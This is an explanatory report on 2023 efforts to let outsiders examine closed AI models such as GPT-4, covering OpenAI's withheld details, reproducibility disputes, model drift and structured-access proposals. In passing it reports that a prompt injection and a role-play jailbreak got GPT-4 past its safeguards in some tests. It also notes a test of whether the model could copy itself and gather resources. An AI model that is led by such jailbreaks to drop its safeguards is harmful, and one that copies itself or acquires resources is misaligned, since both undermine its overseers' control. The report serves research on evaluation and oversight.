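# Proposals in 2023 for outside scrutiny of closed frontier AI models

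## What did OpenAI withhold about GPT-4, and what could outsiders still examine?

Outside scrutiny of an AI model means examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. Anyone can examine a model that its developer has published. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, and the developer decides how much of it they see. In March 2023 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released GPT-4, its most capable model to that date, without telling the public how it had built it. Over the rest of the year, three arrangements took shape that might let outsiders examine closed models. Researchers proposed structured access, meaning use of a model under technical and contractual limits. Seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release, and three developers promised the British government early access.

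GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that receives text (GPT-4 can also receive images) and produces text in reply. The developer first trains such a model on a large amount of writing, called the training data, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program improves these predictions by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with human feedback. People judged its answers, and further training made it more likely to give the kind they preferred.

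Outside software reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns the model's outputs. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one evaluation, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of human candidates on a simulated bar exam. Results like this made it a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Red-teaming is less orderly than evaluation, and people who do it look for weaknesses by deliberately trying to make the system fail or do harm. Developers often describe such work in a system card, their own report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

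### The refusal in the technical report

The release came with a 98-page document, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A short section on its scope gives the recipe in outline. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model (the Transformer is the design that most large language models share), it learned from publicly available data and from data that OpenAI had licensed, and OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. There the description stops. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", OpenAI declined to give details of:

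- the architecture, including the model's size, which is the number of its weights;
- the hardware on which the company trained it;
- the training compute, or the total amount of calculation that went into it;
- the construction of the dataset, which would cover the choice and filtering of texts;
- the training method.

The list ends with "or similar", so it sets no clear limit on what the company might withhold. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that staff spoke to Fortune magazine about their methods only in general terms, and would not give the number of chips or the carbon footprint either.

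The gaps affect even the results that OpenAI chose to publish. One of its main technical claims was that it could forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It trained these by the same methodology, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The constants a and b determine how the loss falls as compute grows, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and reported that the final loss matched it closely. The accompanying graph shows GPT-4's loss on the predicted curve, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers cannot work out how much compute the training took. They also cannot repeat the measurement, because the test text was OpenAI's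 internal code.

OpenAI had told the public much more about GPT-3, the model it introduced in 2020. It disclosed the model's size, 175 billion parameters (or weights), and named the collections of text in the training data. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data company, could therefore explain how OpenAI had filtered the Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, when it prepared GPT-3. Schmidt (2023) complained in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* that neither he nor his readers could know whether a given kind of page had gone into GPT-4. OpenAI had already kept GPT-3's weights private, and with GPT-4 it withheld the description of the model as well.

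### The promise that came with it

Press reports tended to quote OpenAI's refusal to disclose details about GPT-4 but leave out what followed. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, for instance, omits the next two sentences of the technical report. In them, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and pointed to first steps and ideas in the system card. It also said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of more transparency.

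On the day OpenAI refused to publish details of GPT-4, it offered a substitute, which was to let selected outsiders examine what the public could not. The offer was limited, and it combined auditing with advice. In an audit, an independent party examines something against a stated standard and reports a finding. The third parties OpenAI described would receive information and advise the company, which is closer to consultancy. OpenAI did not name them in that passage, set a date or a standard, or say whether they could share what they learned. They were to advise on how much to disclose, but OpenAI kept that decision for itself.

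Outsiders had already done some testing. Starting in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare, and gave them early versions to attack. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The public received OpenAI's account of what these outsiders found. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its choice of experts introduced biases, since they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. It also said that the examples it printed were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular dangers.

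### What an outsider had in spring 2023

Outsiders could read the technical report and the system card, and could question the model itself. The easiest way to question it was to pay for ChatGPT Plus, the subscription version of OpenAI's chatbot, which offered GPT-4 with a usage cap. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had also been running on GPT-4 since February, IEEE Spectrum reported, as Microsoft had confirmed to the press.

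Systematic testing of GPT-4 required the API, which had a waiting list. For testers who got access, cost was hardly an obstacle. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-4*, listed prices of 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, with a default limit of 40,000 tokens and 200 requests per minute. A test of a thousand questions, with 500 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer, would have cost $45 and taken about 25 minutes.

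OpenAI decided who got access to GPT-4. Researchers studying the social effects of AI or its alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could apply for subsidised use through a Researcher Access Program, whose page describes a discount but no deeper access to the model. OpenAI also published the code of Evals, its software for writing and running evaluations, and invited everyone to submit tests that its models failed. It promised contributors priority access to the API in a forum post. Publishing Evals helped outsiders because anyone could now write a test in the format OpenAI itself used, though they still needed access to GPT-4 to run the test on it.

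All this is black-box access, meaning that testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box access would let them see and alter the internals as well. Black-box testers can look for false answers, prejudiced replies and prompts that get round the safeguards, and can compare the model with its rivals on tests of their own. It is much harder for them to learn where an answer comes from. A high exam score, for example, means less if the exam questions were in the training data. OpenAI checked for this itself, found that a minority of the questions had been there, and reported the lower of the scores with and without them. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, had been included in the training data by accident, and it dropped those results. An outsider with an API key might have suspected this but could not have checked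 without access to the training data.

The public also did not have the same model as the experts. The system card described many of the risks using "GPT-4-early", a version with minimal safeguards, because it showed most plainly what the model could do. Customers got "GPT-4-launch", which had the safeguards, so they could not check the statements about the earlier version or measure how much difference the safeguards made. Most people could not use image input at all, because OpenAI was testing it with a single partner, Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired sight. The system card did not cover images or fine-tuning by customers.

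The model could also change during a study. OpenAI planned to move API users automatically to new versions. Testers could keep using the March version by requesting it by name, but at launch OpenAI promised to support that version only until 14 June. The developer of a closed model can also end access to it entirely. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* schedules the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the later GPT-4 Turbo for removal from the API on 23 October 2026. After that, researchers will be unable to repeat experiments on the June 2023 version unless OpenAI publishes the weights or arranges special access.

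### How OpenAI defended its secrecy

The technical report gives both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, put competition first in an interview with The Verge published the day after the release (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became able to cause great harm. He answered "We were wrong" when asked why OpenAI, which its founders had set up in 2015 to collaborate freely with others, had changed its mind about sharing research.

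Sutskever repeated the ranking elsewhere. He told Kahn that competition was the primary reason and that safety was one for the future. In a talk at Stanford, excerpted on 26 April in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a questioner asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. Sutskever replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver, and that the field was in a "competitive phase". He granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among the few who build AI, but thought that publishing a model would be clearly irresponsible beyond some level of capability. By his account, safety explains little of what OpenAI withheld in March 2023.

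The commercial reason for secrecy has some merit. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told IEEE Spectrum that few research groups could have rebuilt GPT-4 even from a full description, but that OpenAI's competitors could. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not obviously from an auditor or a university laboratory under a duty of confidence. The same is true of the fear of misuse, as long as the recipients keep the details confidential. As evidence that they might not, OpenAI could cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers and that had leaked onto the internet only weeks earlier.

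Schmidt also suspected that OpenAI hid its training data partly to make itself harder to sue. Artists were then suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on data open to inspection. If fear of lawsuits was a motive, OpenAI would have reason to withhold the data even from auditors, whose findings might end up in court. There is no proof that it was. When Vincent raised the point, Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

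Critics objected that they could not verify or replicate the results. Sutskever acknowledged merit in having more people study the models, and said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but did not want individual companies to make such decisions. She told Vincent that independent third parties should have a larger role in scrutinising models' risks and judging whether to release them. Governments and researchers took up versions of that idea within months.

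### The main events of 2023

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, with the technical report and the system card.
- **12 June:** Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announces that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.
- **21 July:** Seven companies, OpenAI among them, make voluntary commitments at the White House, which include testing by outside experts.
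- **October:** Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager publish a paper on the access that outside researchers need in order to study frontier models.
- **1–2 November:** The British government holds the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

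## What did critics mean when they said GPT-4 could not be verified?

Nature's news report *GPT-4 is here* (2023) found researchers excited about the model, but many were frustrated that OpenAI had kept its engineering secret. They did not all want the same thing. A researcher who hopes to rerun an experiment needs the model to stay unchanged, while one studying why GPT-4 describes some groups of people less kindly than others needs to know what text it was trained on, which access to an unchanged model doesn't provide.

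Critics used "verifiable" in five senses. The grouping below is this report's own. Several critics raised more than one of these objections, often without separating them.

| Sense | Evidence that would satisfy it | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeating a published result | The same experiment on the same model gives the same result, within random variation | Lasting access to that version |
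| 2. Explaining a behaviour | An account of the training data and method that is detailed enough to trace the behaviour to a cause | Published information, and a way to search the data if they are to check the account |
| 3. Identifying the model | Proof that the model someone tested is the one the developer now serves | Access to fixed versions, a published record of changes, and some means of confirming the label |
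| 4. Testing a safety claim | Results from testers whom the developer does not control | Access, whose depth depends on the claim |
| 5. Showing the public | Methods and findings that anyone can read, unfavourable ones included | Published information |

None of the five strictly requires published weights. Weights would make it easy to repeat a result and would help with safety tests, but they would help much less with the other three.

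### Repeating a published result

Critics could point to the example of Codex, an older OpenAI model that turned plain-language requests into computer code and that researchers had used heavily. In March 2023, the month it released GPT-4, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, found 96 papers that named Codex in their abstracts, which they thought was an undercount. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they argued that other researchers could no longer assess that work or build on it. A newer model cannot replace Codex for this purpose, because if an old result fails to reappear, the researcher cannot tell whether the cause is a difference between the models or a flaw in the original paper.

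OpenAI responded to the criticism by letting researchers apply to keep using Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company would decide who qualified, by criteria it had not explained, and that it offered access only "for a limited period of time". They expected access to GPT-4 to be short-lived too, because OpenAI had committed to keeping each dated version for only three months. OpenAI in fact served the June 2023 version for more than three years, but researchers who began work on it in 2023 could not have counted on that.

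Reviewers were starting to expect papers to use GPT-4 as a baseline, meaning the existing model against which a paper measures its own. Anna Rogers, who studies natural language processing (how computers handle human language), proposed in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that reviewers should not demand comparison with a model unless it is both open and "reasonably reproducible". To count as open, a model must be one that people can download, run offline and pass on even after the original provider withdraws it, and each version must come with a record of its training data. To be reasonably reproducible, its makers must have published enough code and data for someone else to build it again, allowing for some variation. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with up to 176 billion parameters, meets both conditions. Its makers have published the instructions for rebuilding it, although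 hardly anyone has the supercomputer needed to do so.

A developer can let researchers rerun an experiment without publishing anything, by freezing a version of the model and keeping it available. Rogers granted this but saw hardly any incentive for a company to do it. Rebuilding the model, however, requires published code and data. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open AI models are, concludes from the Codex affair that reproducible research has to use strictly open-source models. The affair by itself supports only the weaker conclusion that researchers should not depend on a company that can withdraw a model at three days' notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* finds closed models "generally ill-suited for scientific purposes" but allows for notable exceptions, and asks researchers to justify their choice of model and explain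 how it might mislead them.

### Explaining a behaviour from the data and the training

On the day of the release, Schmidt objected mainly that OpenAI had not described the training data. He wrote that every academic study of such data had found that it shapes what a model produces, often in harmful ways, so people need to know which biases a model has before they can decide where not to use it. He saw no reason to trust OpenAI's choices. For GPT-2, an earlier model, the company had picked out good web pages by counting upvotes on Reddit, a discussion site, and then used that collection as the standard for filtering GPT-3's data.

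Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar case in posts that Gizmodo reprinted. She argued that without thorough documentation of the dataset and the trained model, nobody can understand the biases, work to reduce them, or judge whether the model suits a given use. She accused OpenAI of "wilfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies".

Both were asking what caused the model's behavior. Anyone with access to GPT-4 can measure how often it produces a stereotype, but cannot tell from the count whether the stereotype came from the web pages it was trained on, the people who rated answers during fine-tuning, or a filter. Rogers gave a harmless example. Users had found that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. Someone who didn't know that the training data contained a great deal of chess could mistake this for a remarkable discovery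 about language models, when it mostly shows what is on the internet.

Exam scores raise the same difficulty. OpenAI had dropped its BIG-bench results, but Rogers pointed out that it still reported a score for the writing part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, even though by its own figures that part overlapped completely with the training data. Testing can also spoil later tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. Scientists can then no longer use those problems to find out how a model copes with new ones. According to Rogers's more exact account of the policy, from 1 March 2023 OpenAI did not train on API data by default, but it could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. One careless colleague could therefore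 still expose a public test by pasting it into ChatGPT.

Published information would answer most of this, and a company can publish much of it without releasing the data. Schmidt told Gizmodo that the papers on Google's Gopher and Meta's LLaMA described the size, origin and processing of the training text, although neither company released the full dataset. Such descriptions have to be specific. Two of the collections that OpenAI named for GPT-3, "Books1" and "Books2", made up 16% of the total, and outsiders could only guess which books they held. To check a developer's description, outsiders also need to search the data itself, as they can with BLOOM's.

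Published weights are a poor substitute for a list of the texts a model was trained on. They do make a great deal of research possible, and *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the description of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software.

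### Knowing which model gave the answer

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher whose post Rogers quotes, joked that "ChatGPT can literally be 3 raccoons in a trenchcoat" and nobody outside the company would know. Users see only the product's name and its answers. If the company replaces the model under the same name, all earlier tests describe a model that customers no longer use.

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, measured how much such a replacement could matter. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), they put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both dated versions of each model through its API. The researchers left the hidden instructions at their default setting and set randomness close to the minimum. Their October 2023 revision covers eight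 kinds of task.

The prime-number test became the best known. It consists of 1,000 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. Half of the numbers are prime, so guessing would score 50%. The other half are composite, meaning they have smaller factors, and the researchers drew these at random from between 1,000 and 20,000.

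| Share of correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, without that instruction | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped following the instruction. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, just long enough for "[No]". It called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper's figure of 99.7% is an addition error).

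Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Kapoor and Narayanan disputed that reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, since renamed Normal Tech. They explained that a model gains its capabilities in the long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer does not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which capabilities the model displays and what wording brings them out. A change in behaviour is therefore expected and does not show that the model has lost a capability.

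Kapoor and Narayanan also found a flaw in the test, which in the paper's first version used only prime numbers. A model that always said yes would have scored 100%, and one that always said no would have scored zero. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They took this to mean that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed between March and June.

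The revised paper added composite numbers, and its figures support much of this objection. GPT-4 fell from 97.6% correct to 2.4% on the primes alone, but the drop over the whole set is far smaller. However, the March version recognised about 70% of the composites in the revised test, which does not look like guessing. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference from Kapoor and Narayanan's test, which left out every number with a factor below 30 to exclude the easy cases. Roughly two thirds of all composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, and Chen and colleagues report that the March version handled such numbers correctly. The June version got many of even these right only because it called almost every number composite.

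The two groups also disagree about what the March version was doing when it showed its steps. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its answers, judged the reasoning mostly sound and counted seven correct conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at similar answers and concluded that the model listed the divisors it should try, then gave a result without trying them. The printed answer for 19997 fits that description. GPT-4 probably never had much ability to test whether large numbers are prime, so it had little of that ability to lose.

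Chen and colleagues also submitted the models' answers to 50 programming problems to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judge could not read. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, an improvement on March's 52%.

The changes were larger than random variation can explain. On a set of 1,506 opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for one version and 7.0% for the other. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March and on 22.1% in June.

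Zou was cautious about the headlines. He told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Zaharia confirmed that the study did not accuse OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose. Both sides accept that the behaviour changed. That alone is a problem for verification, because a person who relied in June on a test from March would have been wrong about how GPT-4 answered survey questions and laid out code. The software developer Simon Willison (2023, *20th July 2023*) thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

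One limit of the study is that Chen and colleagues had to trust OpenAI's labels for the two versions they compared. If the company had altered a model without changing its label, they could have suspected it only from a shift in the answers. Rogers noted that outsiders did not know what kind of change led to a new version number, and she suspected that OpenAI continually updated the filters around the model. Fixed versions and a published record of changes would help considerably, but to confirm that a label is accurate, outsiders would still need to trust the developer or have technical proof of the model's identity. Published weights would give researchers a copy that never changes, but they still would not know what the company runs on its own servers.

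### Testing a safety claim without relying on the developer

Jess Whittlestone had called for independent third parties to scrutinise models' risks. Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist at New York University, raised a related concern about research. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he objected that companies do not open their models to "independent inspection or verification" and may change the training data or their business plans at any time.

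Ordinary access is enough for some safety tests. Gizmodo highlighted OpenAI's figure of 0.73% for how often GPT-4 failed on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence snippets. Any API customer could run the same snippets, and could compare the result with OpenAI's if the company explained how it had scored the answers. Soon after GPT-4's release, researchers at the firm Adversera used prompt injection (inserting text that overrides a model's instructions) to make it write an article on how best to destroy the world.

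To measure GPT-4's safeguards, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. When they wrapped each question in a popular jailbreak, a text that asks the model to play an amoral character with no filters, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. This test by outsiders showed that OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards, but that a well-known jailbreak still got past them nearly a third of the time.

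Results like these can more easily refute a safety claim than confirm one. A single harmful answer disproves the claim that a model always refuses, but after a thousand refusals the next prompt could still produce a harmful answer. Ordinary customers cannot test claims about a version with minimal safeguards, such as GPT-4-early. The access a tester needs therefore depends on what the developer has claimed.

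Rogers considered independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", but she saw a further problem. When outsiders report that a closed model's output slanders a group, the company will probably patch that particular output, perhaps before the paper appears. The training data stays the same, so the prejudice may appear in another form, and the researchers have in effect done unpaid work that makes the model look better. Such a fix is useful, but her point was that the published finding soon stops being true of the product while its cause remains unexamined. She recommended studies whose findings a patch cannot so easily address, such as whether people trust a chatbot's simplified answers, or real-world harm that investigators can trace to a model.

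### Showing the evidence to the public

If a developer gave capable, independent experts everything they asked for on condition of secrecy, the experts could test its safety claims, but everyone else would have to trust them as well as the company. Gizmodo raised this worry within days of GPT-4's release. It reported that OpenAI shared some data with outside auditors, but thought the public was unlikely ever to see their full findings.

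Marcus argued in Communications of the ACM that when a product could seriously damage democracy, the public has a stake in the evidence about it, whether or not it buys the product. He does not expect Coca-Cola to reveal its formula, because the public has no particular interest in knowing it, but he would not give the company scientific credit for secret advances either. He objected that AI developers presented their announcements as science, with graphs and abstracts, when nobody had vetted the contents.

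A developer could answer this criticism without publishing everything. Investors never see most of a company's ledgers, but they can read an auditor's signed opinion and look up the standard the auditor applied. The equivalent for an AI model would be a published account of who tested it, which version they tested, what method they used and what they found. It would have to include results the developer dislikes, though testers could still withhold details that would help someone cause harm. OpenAI's fear of competitors is a weak reason to withhold such an account, since a competitor learns little about how to build GPT-4 from a list of its failures.

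### How much developers now disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much information AI companies publish. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta scored highest, with 54 points for Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. The lowest score was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. OpenAI, scored on GPT-4, ranked below Meta but above most of the other companies.

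GPT-4 scored lowest in the areas Schmidt and Bender had complained about. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) scores the model on each indicator for the May 2024 second edition. On training data, GPT-4 got two points out of ten, one for describing how OpenAI had curated the data and one for explaining how it had filtered out erotic text. It got one out of seven for information about the workers who prepared the data and zero out of two for letting outsiders search or obtain it. It also got one out of seven on computing and its environmental impact, with the point given for naming Microsoft as the owner of the hardware.

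Disclosure has since declined. The index's average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the third edition, published in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gave the average as 40, as others do. The score fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones and included companies they had not scored before. It also fell partly because companies cooperated less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

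A high score shows that a company has made statements on many subjects. The index does not test whether those statements are true, so it is relevant to explaining behaviour and informing the public, but hardly relevant to repeating results, identifying models or testing safety claims. Companies that publish weights score better on average, but publishing them does not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that do so, received only 32 and 26 points. IBM received 95, the highest score in any edition, so extensive disclosure is at least possible for a commercial developer.

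OpenAI lost 14 points between the second and third editions. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. In 2025 the researchers assessed OpenAI's o3, a later model than GPT-4, and gave the company no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size and architecture.

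## How would structured access let researchers study a model they cannot download?

A developer can let outsiders work on a model without giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper defines it as using technical and often bureaucratic measures to control how people interact with an AI system. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or building a copy of it.

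Shevlane was writing mainly about how to deploy AI safely. His leading example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and offered through an API, with rules against uses such as spam. He only outlined how the same approach could apply to outside research.

### Using a model without holding it

A file of weights is both information that people can read and copy and a tool they can run on a suitable computer. Shevlane wanted developers to let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. He thought developers could not do this just by choosing which files to publish. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People with only the published files could not generate any replies, but those who found a substitute for the missing code online had the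 whole chatbot. A company also cannot recall a published file if it discovers an unforeseen harm, whereas it can close an account or withdraw a feature.

Developers can control how a model is used through its software or through the procedure for getting access. To keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, for instance, a company could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want it for that purpose. To control copying, developers can start by keeping the weights private. Limiting the number of queries also helps, because a rival could otherwise train an imitation on a large collection of the model's answers.

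These controls also obstruct science, since researchers often have to look inside a system or change it to find out how it works. Shevlane suggested two ways round this. A researcher could write a program to carry out the analysis, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a wider audience, compares the first method to ways of studying health data that protect patients' privacy. It also proposes special logins for researchers, and access to checkpoints, copies of the model from earlier stages of training, so that outsiders could see when an ability first appeared.

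He argued that companies have a reason to cooperate, because no laboratory working alone can understand the safety problems of a very large model or convince customers to trust it. Academics, who cannot afford to build such models, could do much of that work. He did not settle how much of a model's internals a developer could expose before an attacker could steal the model.

### Five kinds of access

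Bucknall and Trager (2023) listed what researchers need, which Shevlane's proposal had not done. Their paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorts nineteen forms of access to language models into five categories.

Sampling means sending the model prompts and collecting its answers, usually with a program that does so many times over. It can include the numbers behind each answer. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

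p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability that the model picks that token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. With only two tokens, whose logits are 2 and 1, the model would pick the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5 and 62% of the time at 2. A tester who uses a single temperature may therefore miss some of the model's behavior. Seeing the probabilities also greatly reduces the sampling needed. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks a hundred times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but the probabilities would show it in one query.

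Researchers use fine-tuning to see how a model's behaviour responds to new training, or to bring out an ability it has learned but does not normally display. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. Some researchers want to write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, to penalise a particular behaviour. Others want to use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Developers usually use this method to train models on human feedback.

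Inspecting means looking at the model's internals without changing them. A researcher might record the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. They could then train a small program called a probe to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. The developer's computer could train the probe and return only its accuracy, so the researcher would not need to see the activations.

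Researchers could also modify the model's internal activations as it runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets the output of one part of the model to zero, or to its average, and observes what the model can no longer do. In path patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The researcher runs the same sentence with Paris in place of Rome, then copies the activations of one component into the run about Rome. If the model now answers "France", that component probably carries the information about the city.

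Bucknall and Trager's last category, "meta", covers information about the model and related materials, such as its training data, checkpoints, and size. A researcher who suspects that the training data included an exam could be allowed to check whether a given string of text occurs there, without seeing the rest. This would let outsiders repeat OpenAI's own check for exam questions in GPT-4's training data.

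Commercial APIs offered few of these forms of access. According to Bucknall and Trager's survey of 10 August 2023, OpenAI provided five of the nineteen, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI's customers could fine-tune only the base GPT-3 models. None of the three companies let customers inspect or modify a model's internals.

### What researchers had to do without

In early April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety to see which models researchers had studied and how they had accessed them. They took 30 from publications since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and found the other 36 by searching for work that cited them.

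| Authors | Model built by their own organisation | API | Open model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Companies and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Almost half of the papers studied a model that the authors or their organisation had built, but only one of the 18 university papers did. University researchers mostly used open models, and they wrote five of the six papers that relied only on an API.

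Because the search started from company publications, the total of 32 overstates how much safety research in general depends on internal access. The difference between company and university authors is harder to attribute to the search. Still, 18 papers is a small number, and the search missed university work that never cited the five organisations.

The kind of access researchers used also varied with a paper's subject. Five of the six API papers were about evaluation. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and interpretability researchers made the most use of model internals, which no commercial API exposed.

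Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve researchers, most for about half an hour, because a count of finished papers leaves out projects that nobody could start. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. One recalled a laboratory dropping entire projects for others that avoided the access limits. Another wanted to study how teaching a model something new changes its behaviour, but could not do so without a practical way to fine-tune. A third had hoped to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API supported only the former.

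Open models could not always substitute for closed ones. Seven of the twelve researchers mentioned abilities that appear only in models above a certain size. One was interested in variable binding, in which a user tells the model, for example, to let X stand for sunflowers and then refers to X. GPT-4 did this easily, while the large open models of the time struggled. The researcher doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task.

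Evaluators were better off. Some said they could still answer important safety questions by sending prompts and reading the answers, provided they could do so cheaply and on a large scale. A doctoral student found the price a barrier, since statistically sound results take many samples. These views came from twelve hand-picked people, so we can't tell how widespread they were, but they do suggest why the university papers cluster around open models and simple prompting.

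### An explanation that one fact overturned

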